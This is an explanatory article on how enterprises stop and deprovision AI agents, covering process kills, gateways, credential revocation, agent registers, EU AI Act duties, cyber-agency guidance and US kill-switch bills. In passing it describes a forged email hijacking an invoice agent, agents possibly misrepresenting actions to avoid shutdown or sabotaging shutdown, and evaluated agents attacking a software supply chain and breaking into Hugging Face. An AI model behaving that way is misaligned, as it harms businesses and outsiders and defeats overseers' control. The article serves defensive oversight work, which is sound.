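# Kill switches and automated deprovisioning for AI agents in enterprises

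## What it means to stop an AI agent in an enterprise

A kill switch for an AI agent is any mechanism outside the agent's control that ends its ability to act. A person or an automatic rule can trigger it. Deprovisioning permanently removes an agent's identity, credentials and entitlements (the permissions attached to that identity). In automated deprovisioning, software does this. Kill switches come from industrial machinery, where an emergency stop halts a machine as fast as possible, even if that damages it, while an ordinary shutdown brings the parts to rest in order. Deprovisioning comes from identity management, the branch of IT that opens accounts when employees join a company and closes them when they leave.

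An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (a standards body for online identity), includes in its definition that an agent has an identity and authorisation to use resources outside itself. Enterprises use that authorisation to let agents change records, send messages and move money.

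### The parts of an agent

A hypothetical company's accounts department runs an invoice agent that reads a shared mailbox, edits supplier records and queues payments through the bank's interface. The agent passes some of the work to a sub-agent, which checks suppliers' bank details and can correct them. At full speed, the invoice agent makes 5 writes a second, where a write is any call that changes something in another system.

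The company usually does not own the model, which runs on a developer's servers and only turns text into more text. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs its tool calls and holds the agent's state. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the model receives a list of tools and emits a structured request to use one, the host software executes the request, and the result goes back to the model and may influence its next choice. The invoice agent's tools are its connections to the mailbox, the supplier database and the bank. The harness, not the model, holds the agent's credentials, which are the keys and tokens that those services accept as proof of permission. Queues hold waiting work, such as a job scheduled for tonight or a payment in the bank's next batch. The bank, the mail provider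 and the model's developer are outside services that the company can send requests to but cannot switch off.

Surapani and colleagues point out that the component that chooses an action, the user who requested the task, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be separate. They also note that an attacker can write to the same mailbox the agent reads from. Suppose a forged email contains text that the model treats as an instruction, and the invoice agent starts replacing suppliers' account numbers with a thief's. If somebody then orders a stop, that order could mean any of five things.

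### Five meanings of "stop"

The most literal way to stop an agent is to end its process. An operator or a script kills the harness, and the model gets no further requests from it. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), a paper on agents in test environments, lists three things that may outlive the process: work the agent delegated to another agent, actions it scheduled for later, and programs it launched that now run independently. Likewise, in the accounts department, a sub-agent that runs as its own process goes on "correcting" bank details, and the job scheduled for tonight still runs. The credentials still work, and many hosting platforms restart a dead process by default, so the invoice agent itself may be back within seconds.

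Refusing an agent's tool calls blocks its effects but leaves its process running. The calls pass through a gateway outside the agent, which allows or refuses each one. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) describe this kind of kill switch in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*. Their system checks the switch at every authorisation, so a stop takes effect on the agent's next action instead of waiting for a credential to expire. A call that bypasses the gateway still succeeds, as it would if the harness held the bank's key and contacted the bank directly. The agent also keeps trying after a refusal. Oswal and Cadeddu observe that a person would read the error and stop, while an agent in a retry loop can fill the table that records its failures. They consider checks inside the agent's own process the weakest option, because one fault can disable both the agent and the checks.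 Both work for Aurite AI, which built the system, and their paper offers design reasoning from private pilots but no measured outcomes.

Revoking the agent's credentials means making them invalid before they expire. Once the mail provider, the supplier database and the bank have registered the change, which takes longer at some services than at others, they reject any request made with those credentials, even from a copy of the agent that nobody knew about. Revocation is harder when the invoice agent has passed part of its permission to the sub-agent. This creates a delegation chain, and South calls revocation along such chains largely unsolved. Some token formats let an agent derive a narrower token without contacting the original issuer, with no clear, immediate way to revoke the derived token as well. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a legal architecture for AI agents, describes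 revocation that invalidates every derived credential, including those of sub-agents. A company has to check that its own systems do this, because otherwise the sub-agent may still have access to the supplier database after the invoice agent has lost its own.

Cutting network access isolates the machine or container in which the agent runs. This can be very fast. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports NVIDIA's own claim that its Sentry hardware design can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it attempts to leave its boundary. However, local programs continue to run with the data they already hold, and the agent's credentials remain valid for anyone who uses them from another machine. Isolation can also start new work. *Safe AI Evaluation* describes a task that starts when a regular signal from the agent stops arriving, and advises disabling that task before stopping the agent. In the accounts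 department, this might be a standby copy of the invoice agent, configured to take over when the main one stops sending its signal.

Deleting the agent's identity removes the account it uses to sign in. In Entra, Microsoft's identity service, companies create agents from a template called a blueprint. According to Microsoft, deleting the blueprint also deletes the agent identities made from it, and nobody can undo the deletion after 30 days. Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about what happens to the agents' user accounts. According to the guidance on deletion, Entra removes them too, but according to a separate answer from Microsoft, they remain, unable to sign in, until an administrator deletes them by hand. In either case, the deletion covers only the company's own directory, so if the bank issued the invoice agent a separate key, that key may keep working until the bank withdraws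 it.

None of the five stops recalls a payment that the bank has already accepted. Such a payment is an in-flight action, meaning work the agent has started or handed on that has not yet taken effect when the stop is ordered. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how institutions interrupt running systems, treats this as characteristic of agents, since control is divided among many actors and a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. A company wants quiescence, in which the withdrawn authority can produce no further effect anywhere. Reaching that state takes a combination of stops. The shutdown controller in *Safe AI Evaluation* uses protected records of what each agent has started to cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. A further check looks for anything that could continue or restart.

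### Suspension, revocation and deprovisioning

Suspension, revocation and deprovisioning commit a company to different things, though people in charge of stopping an agent often use the words interchangeably. Suspension is a reversible stop that keeps the agent's identity and state. For example, Microsoft Entra's "disable" setting prevents an agent from obtaining tokens but keeps its identity and metadata, which investigators can still examine. Revocation withdraws a credential or permission, so an invoice agent can lose access to the bank but still read mail. Deprovisioning is permanent and covers everything the agent was entitled to do.

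Confusing the last two is dangerous. An agent identity that somebody has merely revoked, South warns, may keep its registration and its trust relationships with other systems, and so remain a dormant threat. The opposite mistake is to delete a misbehaving agent on the spot and lose the evidence of what it did. Surapani and colleagues propose a lifecycle of four states, registered, active, suspended and retired, partly to keep revocation and deletion apart and partly to preserve the audit record. Applied to the invoice agent, the states would look roughly like this:

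| State | The invoice agent in this state | Can it act? |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | It has an identifier, an owner and a list of permitted tools, but no working credentials yet | No |
| Active | It holds valid credentials and processes invoices | Yes, within its permissions |
| Suspended | Its credentials do not work; its identity, settings and unfinished tasks remain | No, until someone restores it |
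| Retired | Its credentials and entitlements are gone; the record of its actions remains | No, permanently |

South wants the agent's identity purged from every connected system, while Surapani and colleagues want a record that remains after the identity is gone. A company can do both if it removes every permission and keeps the history in a system that never required the agent's account for access.

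### Why agents differ from employees and ordinary services

Companies have closed accounts for decades, and most of their existing systems for doing so also work for agents. But those systems were designed for accounts that belong to a person or a stable program. A conventional service account runs the same code against the same resources, so an engineer can read the code to find every call it will make. An agent's calls depend on which of its tools the model selects at run time and what values it generates for them. A network rule that lets the invoice agent reach the bank therefore does not limit which payments it may make, a point that Oswal and Cadeddu make about payment interfaces in general. An agent's possible actions can also grow without any change to its code, for example when someone adds a tool.

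An agent may also exist for only a single task, whereas an employee stays for years and a service runs for months. If a control depends on somebody filling in a form before the agent starts, staff will either skip the form or run the agent outside the control. Oswal and Cadeddu add that anyone who can call an interface can create an agent, so a company discovers its agents more than it provisions them. Some of those agents use an employee's login, so their actions look like the employee's in every log, and revoking the login also locks the employee out.

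Agents can also act faster than people can review their actions. South imagines a marketing analyst who tells an agent to shift an advertising budget towards the ads that attract the most clicks. That one instruction could become hundreds of separate calls within seconds, pausing campaigns and transferring funds. If each call needed approval, the analyst would soon approve them without reading. The invoice agent's 5 writes a second come to 300 a minute, more than anyone in an accounts department can read or check against a supplier's file.

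### Switches that people press and switches that rules press

Before a manual switch can stop an agent, someone has to notice the problem, decide that it justifies a stop and reach the control. According to Microsoft, Entra's risk detection automatically flags anomalies such as sign-in spikes, failed access attempts and use of unfamiliar resources, but an administrator must review the report and then confirm the compromise, dismiss it or disable the agent. If the administrator opens the report ten minutes after the invoice agent goes wrong, the agent could already have made 3,000 writes.

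Besides causing delay, manual switches may go unused. Perez describes a February 2026 accident at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, where a man fell and became trapped at the bottom of an escalator. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. Perez argues that a switch is only a technical artefact, while stopping is an institutional practice that determines who may act and on what evidence.

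With an automatic kill switch, people decide in advance when an agent should be stopped. They record a trigger, the condition that starts a stop. For example, if the invoice agent changes more than three suppliers' bank details in a minute, the gateway refuses all its writes, even if no one is awake to order the stop. But the rule doesn't account for why the agent is making the changes, so a legitimate year-end clean-up of supplier records would also set it off. That would be a false stop, an automatic stop of an agent that was doing nothing wrong. A person might have recognised the clean-up, but only after several hundred writes. The case for automation is therefore strongest where harm accumulates quickly and the stop is easy to reverse.

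### Stopping one agent and shutting down a model

Public debate about AI kill switches mostly concerns models, not the agents that companies build on them. A model-level shutdown removes a model from everyone who uses it, and only the model's developer can carry one out, by its own choice or on a government's order. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all its customers after the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from them (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic complied but disputed the reasons for the order, and its other models stayed available. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the company had restored global access to Fable 5 by 1 July.

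If the invoice agent had run on Fable 5, disabling the model would have removed the component that chooses the agent's actions. The agent's credentials would still have been valid, and its queued payments would have gone out. If the harness had a fallback model configured, the agent would have continued almost without interruption. A company also would not want to disable a model that thousands of other businesses rely on because one invoice agent misbehaved.

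The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, is also about models. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* says the bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and that earn their companies at least $500 million a year. A firm that runs an invoice agent falls far below those thresholds. The developer would carry out any emergency order itself, and the order could require much less than a full shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill had not yet passed in late November and that its sponsor wanted it passed before the end of the session. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jason Rebholz, who heads the agent-monitoring company Evoke Security, compares a universal AI switch to shutting down the internet globally.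 He advises IT departments to control the agents they run themselves and to keep other people's agents out of their systems.

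## Who must be able to stop an agent, and what law and guidance require

To control its own agents, a company first has to decide who may stop one. The people who could do this usually work in different departments. At the hypothetical company, the head of accounts knows what the invoice agent is supposed to do, an IT administrator controls its account, and the treasurer deals with the bank. If all three have to agree by phone before anyone stops the agent, it keeps working while they talk.

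### Five decisions to assign before an incident

The company can avoid that phone call with a single page that assigns five decisions to particular people. For the invoice agent, the page might look like this:

| Decision | Who makes it | Limit on their authority |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent is for and what it may access (ownership) | The head of accounts, with a named deputy | Cannot loosen an automatic stop rule alone |
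| Whether to stop it | Any accounts clerk, the IT help desk, the security engineer on duty | Can suspend the agent but not delete it |
| Which automatic rules stop it | The security team and the head of accounts, jointly | Must try out each rule before it takes effect |
| Whether to restart it | The head of accounts and a security engineer, jointly | Must first record what went wrong |
| Who answers for a wrong stop | The head of accounts for the business cost, the security team for a faulty rule | Cannot pass the blame to a clerk who acted in good faith |

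The owner should be one person. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other national cyber agencies, recommends that company policies define who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns its risk. In one of its examples, several agents approve payments or update records together and the result is wrong, but scattered logs make it hard to tell which component caused the error. An owner answers for the outcome even if investigators never find the faulty component. The owner also needs a deputy, because a forged email can arrive while the owner is on holiday. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post for chief risk officers, advises naming a decision-maker and a deputy for each level of escalation.

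Whoever writes an automatic stop rule decides in advance to stop an agent in situations they will not see. A head of accounts whose bonus depends on how many invoices the department processes has a reason to set the limits high, while a security team that never hears from unpaid suppliers has a reason to set them low. If they write the rule together, each has to justify its preferred limits to the other.

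An agent must not be able to set or change its own rules. The six agencies advise companies to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges, and to have designers or operators decide which actions need human approval. Companies should also prevent agents from changing their stop rules. If the invoice agent's account can edit the file containing its limit on bank-detail changes, a forged email can instruct the agent to raise the limit and then change the account numbers.

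Stopping an agent by mistake can lead to late fees or cause a supplier to hold back a delivery. If the clerk who pressed the switch has to justify this to an angry manager, the next clerk will wait for more evidence before stopping an agent. Any cost should therefore come out of the owner's budget, just as the building pays for a false alarm when someone reports smelling smoke. A clerk who repeatedly stops the agent to leave work early can be dealt with through ordinary discipline.

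### Letting many people stop an agent and few restart it

The case for this arrangement depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *H* be the further loss if a faulty agent keeps running until someone more senior arrives, and *C* the cost of stopping an agent that was working properly. If *p* is the probability that the agent is faulty, a stop is the better choice when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as

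*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

Suppose that waiting half an hour would let $40,000 reach a thief's account, and that a needless stop costs $500 in late fees. Stopping the agent then has the lower expected cost if the chance that something is wrong is above 500 / 40,500, or about 1.2%. A clerk who sees a one-in-fifty chance that something is wrong should stop the agent, and a clerk can form that suspicion without understanding how the agent works.

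Based on the same figures, few people should be allowed to restart the agent. Restarting it while it is still faulty exposes the company to the $40,000 loss again, while leaving a healthy agent off for another hour costs little. The person who restarts it therefore needs to be almost 99% sure that the fault is gone. A clerk rarely has the evidence for that, which includes what triggered the stop, whether anyone has stolen the agent's credentials and what is still waiting in its queues.

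The argument weakens as *C* grows. An agent that runs the payroll or dispatches repair crews may do as much damage by stopping as by misbehaving, and if the two costs are equal, the threshold rises to 50%. Untrained staff should not be able to halt such an agent outright, but they could have a narrower switch, such as one that holds new payments. *C* also depends on how quickly somebody can restart the agent. If the only two people who can restart it are away for a long weekend, a needless stop might cost $5,000 instead of $500, and the threshold rises to 11%. The "few" people with authority to restart the agent must therefore include someone who is always on call.

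Another objection is that each additional account that can stop the agent gives attackers one more to steal and use to halt the company's payments. If these accounts can only suspend the agent, the damage is reversible, and a log of who ordered each stop shows which account to block. The risk seems worth taking for the invoice agent, but it may not be for an agent whose work cannot wait an hour.

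Authorising many people to stop an agent does not guarantee that anyone will, as the escalator accident in Somerville showed. A company can reduce this danger by allowing everyone in accounts to stop the agent and making it the duty of one named person on each shift.

### When the agent runs inside a vendor's software

If the company buys the invoice agent as a feature of an accounting suite, the harness runs on the vendor's servers, where the customer cannot end the process or put a gateway in front of it. The customer may not know that the agent exists. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), a press release from the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, points out that employees can activate agents, third-party software can contain them and vendors can deploy them, often without the organisation that runs the network noticing.

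The customer can still cut off access that it granted from outside the accounting suite. It can withdraw the agent's permission to read the mailbox and ask the bank to cancel the key. But if the supplier records are stored in the suite, the customer has no credential to revoke, because the vendor's agent is reading the vendor's database. Only a switch that the vendor provides can stop the agent from editing those records.

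The customer therefore has to obtain its authority to stop the agent through the contract, ideally before it signs. It needs a switch that stops only this agent and that its own software can operate, so that an automatic rule can trigger it. The contract should set a maximum time between the stop order and the agent's last action, specify what happens to sub-agents and scheduled jobs, and bar the vendor from restarting the agent without the customer's consent. A support address monitored only on weekdays does not meet these needs. If a vendor will not agree to these terms, the customer can use the feature to draft payments and let only its own staff send them.

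An outside party can also stop a company's agents. Anthropic's customers lost access to two models in June without having asked for it, and the Bureau of AI post advises companies that deploy other firms' models to work out how an order shutting one down would affect their operations. The owner of the invoice agent should be the vendor's contact for such notices and should know how to pay suppliers by hand.

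### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the most explicit legal duties on stopping AI systems, but they cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These are systems with listed uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and AI in regulated products, such as the safety components of machinery. An agent that sorts job applications is high-risk, but one that pays suppliers' invoices probably isn't.

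Article 14, on human oversight, applies mainly to providers, the companies that develop a system, or have it developed, and supply it under their own name. They must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. An agent that stops after changing one record but before changing the matching one is probably not in a safe state. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output. The Act requires all these abilities only as "appropriate and proportionate", so the required control depends on the system.

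Article 26 binds deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system under their own authority. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An overseer who has to ask a director for permission to act on a fault would seem to lack that authority. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use of the system. It must also inform the provider or distributor, and the national authority that supervises the market, without undue delay. Because the duty is only to suspend use, a deployer that cannot stop the process on the vendor's systems can probably comply by switching off the feature and withdrawing the access it granted.

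An enterprise can fall under both articles. If it builds a high-risk agent on another company's model for its own use, it is both the agent's provider and its deployer. It can also become a provider by repurposing a system, for example by using a general office agent to rank job candidates.

Neither article requires an automatic trigger or sets a time limit in seconds. Article 14 covers what the people overseeing the system can do. An automatic rule that can stop the agent overnight may help a deployer act without undue delay, but it does not replace the human overseer.

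These duties do not yet bind companies, although vendors of agent-control products have claimed that they do. The duties were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force six days before that date and postponed them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. EU financial rules already require companies that trade securities by algorithm to have a kill function.

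### What the cyber agencies and NIST advise

The joint guidance from the six agencies has no legal force, but it is meant for companies that deploy agents as well as those that build them. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published it on 1 May 2026 with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026).

Several recommendations from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners together come close to describing an automatic kill switch. The agencies want people to be able to monitor an agent live and interrupt it during a task, and they want monitoring software to detect unusual patterns and trigger alerts or pauses. They also recommend "trigger-action protocols", which automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. They do not set thresholds or response times for any of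 these, so a company has to choose its own.

The agencies also recommend that agents stop by default in uncertain situations and refer the matter to a human reviewer. This is not a kill switch if the agent's own model has to recognise the uncertainty, because the stop then depends on the agent. A model that mistakes a forged email for a genuine instruction will not flag any uncertainty. The agencies themselves warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown. A company can use the default for cases where the model recognises its uncertainty, but still needs an external stop for everything else.

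The agencies address their recommendation on trigger-action protocols to developers and vendors, and their advice on risk ownership and stopping by default to vendors and operators. A company that buys its invoice agent may therefore be unable to add the automatic restriction itself, and has to check before buying that the vendor built one.

At the start of the document, the agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This is the most awkward advice for the invoice agent, which has nearly the same access as a procurement agent they describe later. That agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool it uses, inherits its privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. The actions carry a trusted agent's identity, so the logs look legitimate and nobody receives an alert. A company that runs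 the invoice agent anyway is departing from the guidance, and the owner should sign for that decision. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects compliance demands to rise and advises companies to record how they reduced the risk (*American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance*, 2026).

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice on agentic AI on 20 August 2026. MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026) reports that the agency urged organisations to limit agents' access, monitor their activity and retain the ability to shut them down. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* emphasises speed, listing rapid halting of agent activity alongside access controls and human oversight.

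The NCSC issued the advice after a government-backed safety assessment in July. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that researchers found 19 instances, across 10 evaluation runs, in which agents took autonomous actions involving real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent attempted to attack an open-source software project through its supply chain. The attempt failed, and the researchers found no resulting harm. The findings show that agents can affect outsiders whom nobody meant to involve, but because they come from evaluations, they do not measure how often a company's invoice agent would misbehave.

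ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, says in *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them* that the NCSC's advice is for designers and operators in organisations of every size, including public bodies. The NCSC tells them to match their controls to the agent's autonomy and their appetite for risk. The advice is not binding on developers or deployers, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace it.

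In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, for organisations that develop or use AI. Its Manage 2.4 provision calls for mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. It also calls for organisations to assign responsibility for using those mechanisms and to make sure that the people responsible understand their role. The framework sets no deadline for stopping a system, and it does not specify whether an agent counts as deactivated while its sub-agent is still running.

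### Proposed laws in the United States and Britain

As of the latest reports on each, none of the three US bills most often linked to kill switches had become law. Two concern companies that develop or sell powerful models, and the third, the Stop Rogue AI Act, concerns organisations that have agents on their networks.

The official purpose of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, is to require certain entities to be technically able to shut down certain technology. Broadband Breakfast reports that on 26 November the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Its duties would fall on the companies that operate the models, not on the enterprises that use them. Penalties would be up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

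The bill's triggers are also much more serious than the problems an accounts department is likely to have. According to Anadolu Agency, they include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, and unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. An order could, for example, reduce a model's computing power or disable one capability. The developer would have to notify affected users where possible. An incident at another company could therefore slow an enterprise's agent or remove a function the enterprise relied on. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern about business continuity.

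The sponsors of the federal kill switch bill may have overstated what it covers. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), presents the bill as a response to that breach. But Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties. The breach began in an internal evaluation, with a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill may not cover it.

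Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States, controlled by the company that develops the model rather than by the government. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate for unanimous consent, which lets a bill advance quickly if no senator objects. Senator Rand Paul objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). His objection kept the bill from advancing quickly but did not defeat it. The day before, Stanciuc (2026) had reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that no AI bill in Congress had a timetable for a vote. Paul worried that an open-ended mandate would reach ordinary uses of AI throughout the economy, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions.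 As Kennedy described the bill, the duty would fall on whoever sells the model, so a hospital or an accounts department would not have to build anything.

British lawmakers rejected an amendment on AI shutdown. More US proposals followed in November, including emergency shutdown powers that California's government recommended and an outline for a federal SAFE AI Act. According to the Bureau of AI post, both are aimed at the developers of the most advanced models, and neither was law when the post was published.

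The Stop Rogue AI Act is the closest fit for a company with an invoice agent. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it in the House in September 2026. Other AI bills had made little progress by then, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). The bill would direct NIST to write standards for controlling agents, including how an organisation can revoke an agent's access at any time. The standards would also cover verifying who built and operates each agent and keeping a continuous inventory of every agent on an organisation's systems, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer. Federal agencies and their contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. For other enterprises the standards would be voluntary, Common Dreams reports.

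## Building the register of agents, identities and owners

Any company that wants to stop agents automatically needs an inventory of the kind the Stop Rogue AI Act calls for, whether or not the bill passes. A company can stop a specific agent only if it knows that the agent exists and can tell it apart from everything else on its systems. A bank recognises an invoice agent only by its key, and a mail provider recognises an agent only by its token, so a stop order has to name the key or token. A register of agents records which keys, tokens and accounts belong to which agent.

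### When four programs share one account

Suppose the invoice agent reaches the supplier database and the bank through a service account called svc-finance. An engineer created the account years ago for a payroll export. Colleagues later used it for two more programs, one that matches card expenses and one that sends month-end reports, and the invoice agent's builder reused it to avoid a week of paperwork. Then a forged email causes the agent to start replacing suppliers' bank account numbers. If the company revokes svc-finance, all four programs stop and staff might be paid late. The company could kill only the agent's process, but while svc-finance remains valid, a second copy of the agent or a thief who has the key could keep using it.

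Sharing the account also changes when a stop is worth ordering. With a loss *H* of $40,000 if a faulty agent keeps running and a cost *C* of $500 for a needless stop, stopping the invoice agent alone made sense once the chance of a fault passed 1.2%. Revoking the shared account adds a further cost, *D*, for the disruption to the other three programs. The company pays *D* whether or not the agent is faulty, so a stop is the better choice only when

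*p* > (*C* + *D*) / (*C* + *H*).

If the late payroll and missing reports cost $19,500, the threshold is 20,000 / 40,500, or about 49%, so a clerk would have to think a fault about as likely as not before cutting off the account. If they cost more than $40,000, revoking the account would cost more than it saved even if the agent were known to be faulty.

Okta, which sells identity software, describes the same problem in *Securing the agentic enterprise* (2026), using a fictional company based on its customers. The company's developers run a document-search agent on a long-lived service account with broad permissions, and revoking the agent's access breaks every other workflow on that account.

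Sharing an account also makes it harder to trace a change to the program that made it. The database log shows only that svc-finance changed a supplier's account number. A rule that counts changes per account will combine the changes made by all four programs, so a burst of activity from the expenses program could stop the payroll. The Hacker News (2025) reported that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security weaknesses, included the reuse of non-human accounts in its top ten risks for such accounts in 2025. The list also includes people using those accounts for manual work, which makes it hard to know who is accountable if an attacker exploits one.

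The remedy is to give each program its own account before an incident occurs. Otherwise, an engineer would have to create three new accounts and find every configuration file that contains the old key, while the agent was still making changes.

Separate accounts may still share a credential one level up. According to Microsoft, an agent identity in Entra has no credentials of its own and relies on its blueprint to obtain tokens. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) notes that a stolen blueprint credential may therefore affect every agent identity under that blueprint. If only the invoice agent misbehaves, the company can disable it alone. But if a thief has the blueprint's secret, disabling one agent leaves the others exposed, while disabling the blueprint stops them all, as Semperis' *Understanding Microsoft Agent Identity Platform* explains. An agent that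 can move money should probably have its own blueprint.

### What a register entry contains

No official format for a register entry exists yet. In the draft NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked industry which details an agent's identity must include. The NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, has published a summary of the replies and is still taking comments, according to its web page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

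A company can work out the fields for itself by asking what its software would have to look up in order to stop the agent at three in the morning. The invoice agent's entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the invoice agent | Use during a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | invoice-agent-01 in the company directory | Tells the gateway and the logs which agent to stop |
| Owner | Head of accounts; deputy, the accounts manager | Gives the software someone to notify |
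| Host | One container in the company's cloud account; a standby copy in a second data centre | Shows where to end the process, and which copy might take over |
| Tools | Read the shared mailbox; edit supplier records; queue payments | Shows which calls to refuse |
| Credentials and issuers | Mailbox token (mail provider); database certificate (company's identity service); payment key (bank) | Shows who has to cancel what |
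| Sub-agent rights | May start one sub-agent, bank-check-01, which can correct bank details | Points to the next entry to stop |
| Dependent processes | Thursday supplier payments; month-end accounts | Shows what a stop will delay |
| Fallback | Two clerks pay urgent invoices through the bank's website | Keeps the business running |

The credentials field takes the most work to fill in, because each issuer has its own way of cancelling a credential and the company's directory may not list the bank's key. The field must also include any credential that the agent uses to obtain others, such as a blueprint's secret. Otherwise, the agent can request a new token after the software cancels the old one. The register should record where each secret is kept and who can cancel it, but not the secret itself, since a register full of working keys would be a very valuable target for theft.

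The owner field can be confusing because products define "owner" differently. Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* defines an owner as a technical administrator and a sponsor as the business owner accountable for an agent's purpose and access. The head of accounts would be the invoice agent's sponsor in Entra. If the company enters an IT administrator as the "owner" and leaves the sponsor blank, the alert goes to someone who can disable the agent but cannot judge whether suppliers can wait until Monday.

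Surapani and colleagues propose a longer entry that also covers the model, the agent's memory and its sources of information. Investigators would need those details after a stop. But their list has no field for dependent processes or a fallback, which largely determine how much harm a false stop does. Without a fallback, employees may be afraid to stop the agent on payment day.

An entry is useful only while it is accurate. If someone gives the invoice agent a tool for issuing refunds and the register doesn't list it, stopping the agent may leave the refund credential working. Surapani and colleagues recommend requiring fresh approval for adding a tool, changing a tool's description or delegating to a sub-agent. The company can enforce this by issuing credentials only through the register, so that an agent gets no key until it has an entry, and no key for a new tool until the entry lists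 that tool.

Staff get round slow procedures, so registering an agent has to be easier than avoiding the register, as Surapani and colleagues advise. They would tolerate filling in eight fields and getting a working credential ten minutes later, but not waiting for a monthly committee. For agents that exist only for a single task, a person can approve a template in advance, and the hosting platform can add an entry to the register each time it starts an agent from that template.

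Existing software can pass some of these details between systems. Companies already use the SCIM standard to create, update and close employees' accounts across many applications. South describes an experimental extension that gives agents their own type of SCIM record, with owners and group memberships. If a bank or small supplier portal doesn't support SCIM, the company still needs an entry for it in the register and a tested way to cancel the agent's key.

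### Four ways to give an agent an identity

How precisely a company can stop an agent depends largely on the kind of identity the agent uses:

| Identity | What a stop can separate | What it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed user login | One person's access from everyone else's | The agent from that person |
| Shared service account | One group of programs from the rest | The agent from the other programs in the group |
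| Own directory entry | The agent from all people and other programs | One running copy of the agent from another |
| Short-lived workload identity | One running copy from another, if the platform identifies each copy | Anything at services that do not accept the identity |

Borrowed logins are common because they need no setup. An employee who runs an agent on a laptop often lets it use the account already signed in there. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that this lets the agent impersonate the employee with broad access, and that local agents make a central register hard to maintain. If the head of accounts had lent the invoice agent their own login, disabling that login to stop the agent would also lock out the person who has to deal with the incident.

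Giving the agent its own entry in the company directory solves that problem. TechInformed reports that the joint guidance from the six cyber agencies goes further, recommending that developers build each agent as a distinct cryptographic principal with its own keys or certificates. NIST notes that a static key does not prove identity, because any person or program that holds it can use it. A directory entry for the invoice agent therefore achieves little if the bank's key is also in another program's settings file.

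With a workload identity, the agent never holds a long-lived secret. The hosting platform checks facts that the agent cannot choose, such as what software is running, on which machine and under which account. If these match the approved settings, the platform issues a certificate that expires within minutes, and the agent presents it whenever it connects to another service. Oswal and Cadeddu explain that the platform revokes access by no longer issuing new certificates. The last certificate works until it expires, unless something else blocks the agent first.

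The best-known framework for workload identities, SPIFFE, depends on control of the machines where the software runs. South points out that an outside organisation cannot see those machines and so has no basis for trusting SPIFFE's checks. The company's own supplier database could accept the invoice agent's certificate, but the bank would probably require a key that it issued itself.

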